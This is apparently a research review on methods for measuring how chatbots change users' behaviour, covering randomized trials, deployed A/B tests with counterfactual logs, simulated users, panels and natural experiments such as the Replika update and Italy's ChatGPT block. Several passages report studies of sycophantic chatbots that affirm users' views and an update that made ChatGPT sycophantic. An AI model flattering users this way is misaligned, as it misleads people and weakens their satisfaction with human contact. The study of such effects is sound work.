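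Attachment peaked with a moderately warm model and was lower with the warmest. This dose-response curve shows the causal effect of the model's warmth, not of hours of use. Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions raised people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6 points and their stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8, both on 100-point scales. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health.

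Those were all self-reports, but the trial also measured behavior. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Overall, 44 percent said goodbye. The rate varied with the model's warmth, but it was high even with the coldest version, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. Warmth clearly raised self-reported attachment, but the evidence that it changed behavior was much weaker.

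In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half those of people who had used the AI for a month. The researchers did not randomize people between the two studies, and they say the comparison is not causal, so the difference does not show that a month of use creates attachment.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which randomly assigned US adults to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks, and the analysis covered 1,364 people. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but did not report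 spending less time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to the sycophantic AI making people feel almost as well understood as the humans in their lives did. That may be right, but it rests on a mediation analysis, which traces an effect through an intermediate step. The researchers randomized the chatbot but not how understood people felt, so the link between feeling understood and satisfaction is correlational.

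Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. They randomized whether the AI used personal information, and concluded that repeated exposure explained several changes better than personalization did. But all the participants had repeated exposure, so the trial did not test its effect by randomization. Answering the same questionnaire every day could have caused some of the changes.

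### Asking people whether they followed advice

The trial closest to Nora's situation measured whether people followed an AI's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute experiment with 2,302 people. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the trial had a long follow-up but did not test weeks of use. Most were randomly assigned to discuss their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group.

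Neither the 75.6 percent nor the 16-point gap is the share of people whose behaviour the AI changed. Someone who had already booked a doctor's appointment before the AI told them to see a doctor could count as having followed its advice. The groups also received different advice, and trying a new recipe is not the same act as changing how you manage an illness. A better trial would ask both groups about the same act, such as seeing a doctor, and check the answers against appointment records.

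The experiment also randomized whether the model had personal information about the user. Having that information raised the rate at which people reported following advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. This comparison is fairer because both groups were discussing personal problems. Other findings were only correlations. More than 60 percent of people reported following even high-stakes advice, but the researchers did not randomize the stakes. People who followed advice also reported larger gains in well-being, including those in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

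Exercise is easier to study because step counts don't rely on people remembering whether they took advice. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compares an empathetic coaching chatbot with a less empathetic one over several weeks and reports that step counts tended to improve more with the empathetic version.

### Dropout, fading effects and model updates

Longer trials give people more time to drop out. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 86 percent of the long-break group completed the final survey, against 74 percent of the control group, perhaps because the long break paid much better. The researchers used a statistical method that keeps everyone in the analysis and assumes that the recorded data account for who went missing. Reweighting the people who stayed gave similar results. Neither method helps if people left for reasons the surveys did not record, such as a sudden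 change in their social lives.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout across conditions, but 15.7 percent of people assigned to an AI did not finish, compared with 10 percent of people without one, who had far less to do. Comparisons between the AI groups are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the group that had no AI.

Some trials analyse only the people who finish. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days and analysed the 155 who completed it. The researchers had preregistered this choice, but the finishers were still not a random group. Dropout was fairly even, as about 12 people left the chatbot group and 16 left the control group. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper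 Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

Software faults can lose data even when participants stay in the trial. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a trial of chatbot avatars that promoted sustainable shopping, a caching fault during the middle session erased many records in the chatbot groups. That left 13 to 21 people in each of the five chatbot groups and 56 in the control group, which had no chatbot. The researchers used a later session for their main comparisons. The shopping choices were also hypothetical.

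An effect can also fade as the novelty wears off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Sadness about the conversations ending grew over the same month. A one-day trial would have overstated how much people enjoy a warm chatbot and missed their growing attachment to it.

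Even a month may be too short to study a lasting change in behaviour. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month trial of AI agents that support physical activity, with a three-month phase after the support ends. The last phase matters because some persuasive techniques weaken people's own motivation, so people may exercise less once the technology is gone.

The company may also change the model during a trial that lasts months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists updates during a study as a threat to the study's validity and recommends keeping the same version throughout. If a company updates a chatbot halfway through a trial, the comparison with a group that has no chatbot is still fair, but the result is an average over two models. If the effect fades, it is also hard to tell whether people got bored or the new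 model behaved differently.

Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The drawback is that their experiments ran from January to April 2026, so the results describe a model that was already more than a year old.

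## Experiments and counterfactual logs inside deployed products

A model update in the middle of a trial causes problems for outside researchers, but the company releasing it can run an experiment by giving the new version to a random half of its users. The company decides who gets the new version and when, and it stores the conversations. The experiment also captures ordinary use, since users bring their own questions and are not paid to chat.

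### Assigning users to versions

Suppose a provider's chatbot has a safeguard that refers questions about stopping a medicine to a pharmacist. To test whether the safeguard changes what people do, the provider can randomly assign each account to a version with or without it. Software often does this by hashing, which turns an account's identifier into a number that looks random but never changes for that account. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used hashing on 100 shopping, travel and service websites with 14.8 million visitors. Some visitors got no sales chatbot, some got one running Tannenbaum's own model, Javo, and some got one running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with human staff. Returning visitors kept the same version for all five months.

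Keeping the version fixed matters for someone like Nora. If the provider randomly chose a version for each conversation, she would use both within a week, and nobody could trace what she did the next Monday to either one. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) randomized by conversation, but it compared users' ratings of AI agents that write software, and each rating applied to a single conversation.

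The visitors with no chatbot were a holdout, a group from which a company withholds a feature to measure its effect. Revenue per visitor was 10.0 percent higher among those offered Javo than in the holdout (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can withhold a safeguard or a memory feature from some users in the same way. But it can't keep people from using chatbots altogether, because those it excludes can use a competitor's.

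Software faults can spoil the comparison, so careful teams first run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same thing and any difference beyond chance points to a bug. In Tannenbaum's study, 98 of the 100 sites passed. Teams also check that the groups are the planned sizes. Two sites failed that check because a consent banner had recorded some events twice.

Online shops have an advantage because the purchase happens in the same system as the chat. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied 44,614 shoppers who asked a large retail platform for help before buying. The platform gave a random two-thirds of them a chatbot and sent the rest an automatic notice that no help was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent. The platform did not release the transcripts, citing confidentiality and privacy, so the experiment can't show which replies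 increased sales. Three of the five researchers worked for the platform as employees or consultants during the project.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to judge because most of the actions that matter happen outside the chat. In its account of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI describes testing promising models on a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of these measures would show what Nora decided, and she might well have given the message about diet and exercise a thumbs-up.

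### Counting only the users whose replies would differ

Most users never ask about stopping a medicine, so the safeguard can't affect them. Suppose the provider assigns one million users to each version, and the two versions would reply differently to only 2 percent of them. The provider measures whether users contact a doctor or pharmacist within a month. Without the safeguard, 20 percent of users do. The safeguard raises this to 25 percent among the 2 percent who would get different replies.

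| | All users | Users whose replies would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Users in each group | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Effect, in percentage points | 0.1 | 5 |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 0.057 | 0.42 |
| z (effect divided by standard error) | 1.8 | 12 |

Across all users, the effect is 2 percent of 5 points, or 0.1 point, and z falls just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. Among the affected users alone, z is about 12, because the comparison leaves out the other 980,000 people in each group, who add only chance variation. Without knowing who was affected, the provider would need about 46 million users per group to reach a z of about 12.

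Engineers call this triggered analysis, because it counts only users who triggered a difference between the versions. It depends on counterfactual logging, which means that each time the system replies, it records which version the user was assigned and what the other version would have done. The provider can still report the effect on everyone by multiplying the 5 points by 2 percent, which gives 0.1 point with a margin of error of about 0.016 instead of 0.11. *Zero to Hero* (2021) calls this trigger-dilute analysis and notes that it is impossible unless the company recorded who in the control group would have triggered the difference.

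Online advertisers faced this problem years ago. An advertiser can randomly make some people ineligible for an ad, but many eligible people never see it either. The advertiser therefore needs to know who in the control group would have seen the ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) solved this by having the advertising platform run a simulated auction that includes the missing ad. When that ad would have won, the platform logs a "ghost ad" and shows the person whatever ad it would otherwise have shown.

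Websites sometimes reject a winning ad, and the platform can't observe those rejections for an ad it never sent. So the version that Google adopted simulates the auction for both groups and compares the users in each group who were predicted to see the ad. Johnson and colleagues warn against comparing people who saw the ad with people who were only predicted to see it, because the prediction is imperfect and the two sets of people may differ. In a two-week test with a sporting-goods retailer, the ads raised sales by 10.8 percent among the 566,377 users predicted to see them. An analysis of all users would have needed a sample roughly 6 to 16 times as large for the same precision, depending on the outcome measured.

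This logic works only if the version a user gets doesn't influence whether that user reaches a point where the versions differ. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states this assumption formally. Tannenbaum relied on it to compare Javo with GPT-5.2 only among visitors who wrote to the chatbot. Both chatbots had the same button and greeting, and visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. Almost identical shares of visitors wrote to them (8.07 and 8.06 percent). The human chat looked different from the start and 5.80 percent wrote to it, so the people who used it may have differed from those who used the chatbots.

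Among visitors who wrote, Javo's rate of purchases, bookings and sales leads was 21.6 percent higher than GPT-5.2's. Tannenbaum also reports 16.9 percent more revenue per visitor across all visitors, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. Visitors who never wrote saw the same thing in both groups, so the whole gain had to come from the 8 percent who did. Under the conversion rates the study assumed when planning its sample size, those visitors would make about 29 percent of purchases, and a 21.6 percent improvement among them would raise the total by only about 6 percent. Much larger orders from visitors who wrote could explain the difference. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review, so the study's design is more useful than its reported figures.

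It is also hard to decide when two language models have given different replies. Their wording will nearly always differ, so a literal comparison would flag almost everyone and eliminate the gain in precision. The provider needs a rule about substance, such as whether the reply recommends speaking to a pharmacist, and must apply it the same way in both groups. Generating both replies to every message also roughly doubles the computation. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) proposes checking only a sample of cases and shows that the resulting bias shrinks as the sample grows. A safeguard that acts only when a classifier flags a message takes less computation to study, because the provider can run the classifier in the control group without acting on its flags.

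### Reweighting what the system logged

Some systems choose among several replies at random, with probabilities that depend on the user. Analysts can then use the log to study untried rules for choosing replies, as long as it records the assignment probability, which is the chance that the system would give that user that reply.

Imagine that 2,000 users ask about stopping a medicine, and half of them mention a symptom. The system either refers them to a pharmacist or gives general information. It chooses the referral with probability 0.8 for people who mention a symptom and 0.2 for everyone else.

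| | Stopped after a referral | Stopped after general information |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a symptom | 160 of 800 | 60 of 200 |
| Mentioned no symptom | 10 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Total | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The totals make the referral look harmful, but only because the system sent it mostly to people who already had a reason to stop. Within each row, fewer people stopped after a referral. The inverse-probability estimator corrects the totals by dividing each outcome by the probability of the reply that the person received:

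if everyone got the referral: (160/0.8 + 10/0.2) / 2,000 = 12.5%

if everyone got general information: (60/0.2 + 80/0.8) / 2,000 = 20%

The analysis counts a person five times if they had a one-in-five chance of getting the reply they got. After this correction, the referral lowers the stopping rate by 7.5 percentage points.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, developed this approach for the system that places ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They wanted to know how many clicks a different scoring model would have produced, using data they had already collected. In their general form, each logged outcome gets a weight equal to the probability of the logged action under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one:

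estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ outcome × (new probability / old probability)

If a system always gives the same reply in a given situation, its logs contain no other replies to reweight, so Bottou and colleagues insist on data from active randomization. Rare replies also cause problems. If the system gave a reply with probability 0.001, one person who received it counts as a thousand, and that person's behavior can dominate the result. Bottou and colleagues set the largest weights to zero and calculate how far this could have shifted the estimate.

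The weights become more extreme in conversations because they multiply from turn to turn. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give each logged reply, a ten-turn conversation gets a weight of 1,024. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) avoids this by evaluating each turn separately, using the coach's choice of tool and style instead of its exact words. The assignment probabilities were not recorded at the time, so the researchers had to estimate them afterwards with a statistical model. They do not claim an unbiased estimate of the coach's long-run value. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes evaluating language models from old logs without probability ratios, but the method still relies on conversations that took place for information about how users react.

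### When the two conversations diverge

A counterfactual log records what a different model would have said next, but it can't show what the user would have done in response. Suppose that on Nora's fifth evening, her chatbot brought up diet and exercise, and the provider logged that a safer model would have told her to ring her pharmacist. Nora then asked which foods to avoid. Her question and everything after it make little sense as a continuation of the safer reply.

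Ghost ads have the same limit. A platform may show more ads to someone who visited the shop's website because of the first ad, and fewer to someone who has bought something. The simulation can't reproduce this for the control group, because nobody knows which of its members would have responded to the ad. Johnson and colleagues therefore rely on the first ad, because until then the system has treated both groups identically. In a chatbot, the equivalent is the first message to which the two versions would reply differently. From that point, the provider lets the conversations diverge and counts everything users do, including on days when they never mention medicines.

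The result is the effect of using one version instead of the other from that message on. It doesn't isolate the effect of the sixth evening's reply, because by then the groups have had different conversations. To study that reply, the provider would have to randomize again on the sixth evening and record the new probability.

### Replay and simulated users

Bottou and colleagues explain when a company can replay past data instead of running an experiment. An engineer can replay labelled photographs through a new image classifier because every step from the classifier to the error count is known. Replaying old conversations through a stored model doesn't meet this condition, because one of the steps is a person's response, and the company doesn't know how that person would have responded to a different message.

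Replay is still a good way to study how the chatbot behaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes giving a candidate model the beginnings of past conversations and examining its next replies. A summary called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* covers the results for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. The method was hardest to apply when the model used tools, because realistic behaviour then depends on files and other outside material.

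A single rerun is not enough to establish even the model's side of the conversation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations, describes each trial as a fresh roll of the dice. If the message about diet appears in 70 of 100 reruns of Nora's fifth evening, the provider has learned how likely that message was, but one rerun without it would prove very little. The reruns must also start with the same instructions, memory and search results. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the full state of the agent and its surroundings at chosen points so that they can resume from them. If the company has retired the model and deleted its files, no one can do this, and running the successor would only show how a different system behaves.

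To continue a conversation past the first new reply, researchers sometimes have another language model play the user. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants. They may work for judging the quality of replies, but reproducing human behaviour is harder. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a standard simulator ranked search systems much as official assessors did, but wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, while humans scored 92.7.

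*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with simulated users that more realistic writing would not solve. It describes a simulated 30-year-old man who talks with one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the language model playing him may start writing as a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, as someone less active. The two groups then contain different people despite starting from the same description, so the comparison is confounded even though it looks like a randomized trial. Lin and colleagues detect this by asking the simulated users about something the conversation could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between groups, the simulation has changed the people. Adding relevant details to the description beforehand reduced the bias but is not guaranteed to remove it.

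Training a simulator on real logs can introduce a different error. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) examine simulators trained on conversations labelled by how they ended. In their example, one recommendation leads to a purchase 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the old system made each half the time. A new system that always makes the better recommendation should succeed 80 percent of the time, but the simulator still predicts 50 percent because the labels reflect the old system's choices. They recommend describing simulated users only by traits fixed before the conversation, or updating the users' state at each turn based on the conversation so far.

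Simulating Nora with a language model could help a provider find conversations worth testing in a proper experiment. But the simulation can't establish the real Nora's Y(0), because the simulated reaction to the safer reply is only the model's prediction.

### Linking a chat to an act elsewhere

Large providers have enough users to study even rare acts, so the main difficulty is connecting a conversation with what the user did afterwards.

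Advertisers already have tools for linking activity in a chatbot to what people do afterward. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains how a shop can report purchases and registrations through code on its website or a direct data feed, and how OpenAI matches them to clicks on ads in ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*, in August 2026 OpenAI also began reporting purchases made within a day of seeing an ad without clicking it, separately from its main total.

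These reports show only that the purchase came after the ad. Someone who asks ChatGPT about running shoes was probably going to buy some anyway. In the sporting-goods experiment, the ads raised sales by 10.8 percent, so about 90 percent of the sales among people eligible to see the ads would have happened without them. Crediting the ads with every sale would have overstated their effect about tenfold. OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* lists some partners that offer incrementality measurement, the industry's term for estimating how many sales the ads caused. Thrad's *How to Measure ChatGPT Ads*, a guide from an advertising vendor, recommends running ads in some regions and not in others. Even a perfect test of this kind would not measure the effect of the chatbot's answers, which OpenAI keeps separate from the ads.

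Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked opted-in users' web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the week after a chatbot recommended a brand that a person had shown no recent interest in, searches for that brand rose by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its website by 2.4, compared with the same person's earlier weeks. Searches for similar brands that the reply left out, and visits to their websites, barely changed, which is good evidence against a general burst of shopping. But the person may have mentioned the brand because they already wanted it. Iannelli and Ai, who work for a company that sells this kind of measurement, accept that only randomization could rule that out.

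The same linkage is far more sensitive when the outcome is a missed prescription or a hospital admission. OpenAI promises in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that advertisers can measure results without receiving conversations or personal details. A similar arrangement could work for health. The provider would send coded identifiers and the version each person was assigned to an independent research body, a pharmacy chain would send coded refill records, and the research body would publish only group totals. Coding alone does not make people anonymous, because anyone who has a person's email address and knows the coding method can produce the same code.

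The provider should ask for consent before assigning people to versions of the chatbot. If it asked afterwards, a friendlier version might persuade more people to agree, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Even with consent beforehand, the experiment measures the effect only on people who agreed. The provider also shouldn't withhold a safeguard just out of curiosity. If it has strong evidence that a safeguard prevents serious harm, it should give the safeguard to everyone. If it can't do that at once, it can randomize the order in which people receive the safeguard.

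### The records a provider must keep

A provider that has kept the model can regenerate old replies, but it can't randomize past conversations and may be unable to recover the odds it used. The methods in this section need the records listed below. The list doesn't cover how to authenticate a transcript or what an auditor may demand.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Each user's assigned version, with dates and the assignment probability | Comparing groups and reweighting outcomes |
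| What the user actually received, including failed or blocked replies | Separating assignment from exposure |
| The first message to which the versions would reply differently, logged in both groups | Triggered analysis |
| Both replies to that message, and the rule for calling them different | Checking that the rule treated the groups alike |
| The conversation, with times | Establishing what came before the act |
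| The model files, instructions, safety filters and sampling settings | Rerunning the system that the user met |
| Memory, retrieved documents and tool results at each turn | Restoring the same starting point |
| The source of the outcome, the time window, the matching method and the consent | Linking the chat to an act elsewhere |
| Deleted accounts, lost data, and users who appear under two identities | Finding uneven dropout and mixed-up groups |

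## Following users over time without random assignment

Researchers outside an AI company can't choose which version of its chatbot a user gets, and even the company can't randomly assign someone to years of companionship with a chatbot. Researchers can still use a panel to follow people over time who made their own choices about using a chatbot, or use a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a government block, changes who can use one.

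People have reasons for turning to chatbots, and those reasons may also explain what happens to them afterward. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people in which daily users of generative AI had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI may have made some of them depressed, but depressed people may also have sought something to talk to. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. Studies of persuasion face the same problem, because someone who already half supports a cause is more likely to ask a chatbot about it.

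*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) outlines a study that would track chatbot use through self-reports and app logs for 12 months and look for new cases of depression. Apart from selection, it warns that chatbot use may displace other activities and that the chatbot itself may change between measurements.

### Comparing people with themselves

One way to deal with selection is to compare each person with the same person at another time. Take a patient who usually misses one dose a month but misses five in months when he asks a chatbot about side effects. His age and his lifelong distrust of doctors can't explain the four extra doses, because they were the same in every month. A fixed-effects model makes this comparison for everyone in the panel at once:

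missed doses = person's own baseline + month effect + β × chatbot use + error

The baseline, or fixed effect, absorbs everything about a person that stays constant, whether or not anyone measured it. The month effect absorbs whatever affected everybody that month, such as a news story about the drug. β is the average difference between a person's months with the chatbot and the same person's months without it. Only people whose use changes provide information about β, and they may be a small part of the sample.

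The model can't remove the effect of a cause that changes over time. Nora's dizziness began shortly before she opened the chatbot, so if we compared her with herself a month earlier, we would attribute the effect of the dizziness to the chatbot. The model also can't show whether the conversation or the change in behavior came first when both happened in the same month.

### Cross-lagged models

To separate the two directions, many panels use a cross-lagged model. It predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

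later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use + error

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness + error

A positive b is supposed to mean that chatbot use leads to loneliness, and a positive d that loneliness leads to chatbot use. But stable differences between people can produce both. Imagine that some people have a lasting tendency to be lonely, which also makes them use chatbots, and that neither thing affects the other. If every correlation among earlier use, earlier loneliness and later loneliness is 0.5, then

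b = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

The model produces a sizable effect estimate where no effect exists. A single survey measures the lasting tendency imperfectly, so chatbot use helps predict later loneliness by providing a second clue to that tendency. By the same arithmetic, d is also 0.33.

A newer version, the random-intercept model, separates each person's usual level from their ups and downs. It needs at least three waves of data and still can't rule out a third factor that changes over time. The gap between waves also matters because surveys four months apart will probably miss an effect that lasts a week.

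*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* used four surveys, spaced four months apart. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not predict a loss of social connection on a broader measure. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The researchers also asked about major life events and found that breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, which counts against breakups as a confounder. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, says that chatbot use can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness, a more careful claim than the one in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, which reports that even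 small increases in use "made a difference".

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* shows how hard these models can be to interpret. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were more socially anxious at the next wave, and socially anxious students were lonelier at the wave after that. But each extra point of perceived support went with slightly lower loneliness at the next wave. The researchers call their results predictive associations, not causal effects.

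In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk with invented or famous characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their later well-being (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). The researchers did find an indirect path, in which heavy users tended to remain heavy users, spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But they measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, which can't show which of these changed first. For example, people whose friends had moved away might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. The path is also very weak. A person one standard deviation higher in engagement at follow-up would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through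 lost time with other people.

Comparing people at one point in time and following them over time can give different results in the same sample. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. People who used ChatGPT for questions and advice were lonelier and had lower well-being at a given time, but this indirect link did not appear over the six months. The researchers suggest that the effect may be short-lived. Selection would produce the same pattern, because lonely people would use ChatGPT more throughout the study without becoming lonelier.

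Nearly all of these outcomes are feelings. Time spent with other people is behaviour, but Zhang's participants estimated it themselves. None of these panels tracked whether participants stopped taking medicines, gave away money or harmed themselves.

### Difference-in-differences

When an event affects one group but not another, researchers can compare how much each group changed. In this invented example, one country blocks a chatbot and its neighbour doesn't. The figures are the share of patients who don't collect a repeat prescription.

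| | Before the block | During the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the block | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Neighbouring country | 10% | 8% | −2 points |

effect of the block = (15 − 20) − (8 − 10) = −3 points

Subtracting the neighbour's change removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as the season. The countries may start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the block, the first country would also have fallen by 2 points. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier months, but not whether they would have kept doing so during the block. A pharmacists' campaign in only one country, for example, would make the comparison misleading.

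The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. The neighbour's rate fell by 2 points, or one-fifth. If the first country's rate would also have fallen by one-fifth without the block, it would have reached 16 percent, and the block's effect would be only 1 point.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to Reddit posts. They identified users of Replika, a companion app, by phrases such as "my Replika", and compared the year before each person's first post in a Replika forum with the year after. The three comparison groups were people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI. To make the groups alike, they calculated a propensity score, the estimated chance that someone with a given posting history would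 be in the Replika group, and compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users.

Language that a classifier associated with suicidal thoughts increased by 28 to 52 percent more among Replika users than in the three comparison groups, and lonely language increased by 63 to 106 percent more. The researchers tested for parallel trends, and the difference-in-differences models also showed increases relative to all three groups.

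This is worrying, but the date of a first forum post may differ from the date of first use, and a person may join a companion forum because life is getting worse. Their posting history won't show a bereavement they haven't mentioned yet. Joining also gives people a place to discuss loneliness, so their language could change more than their feelings. The study measured one behavior, how often people posted on Reddit, but its difference-in-differences estimate was positive compared with voice-assistant users and negative compared with the other two groups.

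The multi-week trials show that randomizing companion use can be practical and ethical, at least for volunteers and mild exposures, though Yuan and colleagues argue that it would be neither.

### When the chatbot suddenly changes

Individual users don't choose when a company updates its product, which removes one source of selection. In February 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had taken part in it began to change the subject.

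*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts in Replika forums from that January and February. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 before the change (0.13 percent) to 63 of 9,721 after it (0.65 percent). The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the difference-in-differences was 12 points.

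The study compares posts from before and after the app changed, but doesn't follow the same people over time. Daily posts quadrupled, so many of the later ones may have come from upset users who had previously been silent, while contented users had little reason to write. In 32 of a sample of 100 posts about serious mental health effects, the writers blamed changes in the app for their struggles. De Freitas and colleagues concede that this part of their work can't establish causation. In a follow-up, they randomly assigned companion users to imagine an update that made their companion cold or one that changed nothing. Those who imagined the cold update expected to mourn more, but they were predicting their reaction to an imaginary event.

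The removal may also have affected Yuan and colleagues' results. They identified Replika users from posts from January 2023 onwards, and some of them may have joined the forums because the removal upset them.

OpenAI caused a similar shock in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, before it announced the model's retirement in early 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the replacement as a natural experiment and examines posts from the first 48 hours. It finds language of attachment in 78.4 percent of the Japanese posts and 38.2 percent of the English ones. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) sorts 1,482 posts by theme and describes people who felt they had lost a trusted colleague.

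These studies show how people who posted described the loss. They lack a comparison group of people who kept the old model, and they don't show what anyone did next. A post about feeling abandoned is mainly evidence of a feeling, not of behaviour such as cancelling a subscription or calling a friend. Losing a companion is also a different exposure from having one, so grief at the loss doesn't show that the companion had been doing good or harm.

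Italy's block on ChatGPT, from 1 April 2023 until late that month, gives better evidence about what people did because programmers' work leaves public records. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study followed 88,022 users for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced a combined count of new projects, code changes and proposed changes by 6.4 percent.

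Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same block on the same site. They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after. In the first two working days after the block, less experienced Italian developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something, while experienced developers' overall output did not clearly change. This contrasts with Bonabi and colleagues' conclusion that novices gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT.

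An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that output fell by about 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. That figure came from software releases by users who listed an employer or other organization. It was the only statistically significant effect among eight comparisons for those two days (four measures of output, each for users with and without an affiliation).

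The results disagree partly because the studies cover different periods. In the first few days, developers may have been busy finding ways around the block, and the 2023 paper found that use of tools for doing so rose. Over four months these disruptions matter less, but something else is more likely to happen in one country and not the others. The longer study is more relevant to lasting changes in behaviour, though I would not treat 6.4 percent as settled when the short-run results for novices go in the opposite direction. Claude, Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also remained available, so the comparison was not with developers who had no AI.

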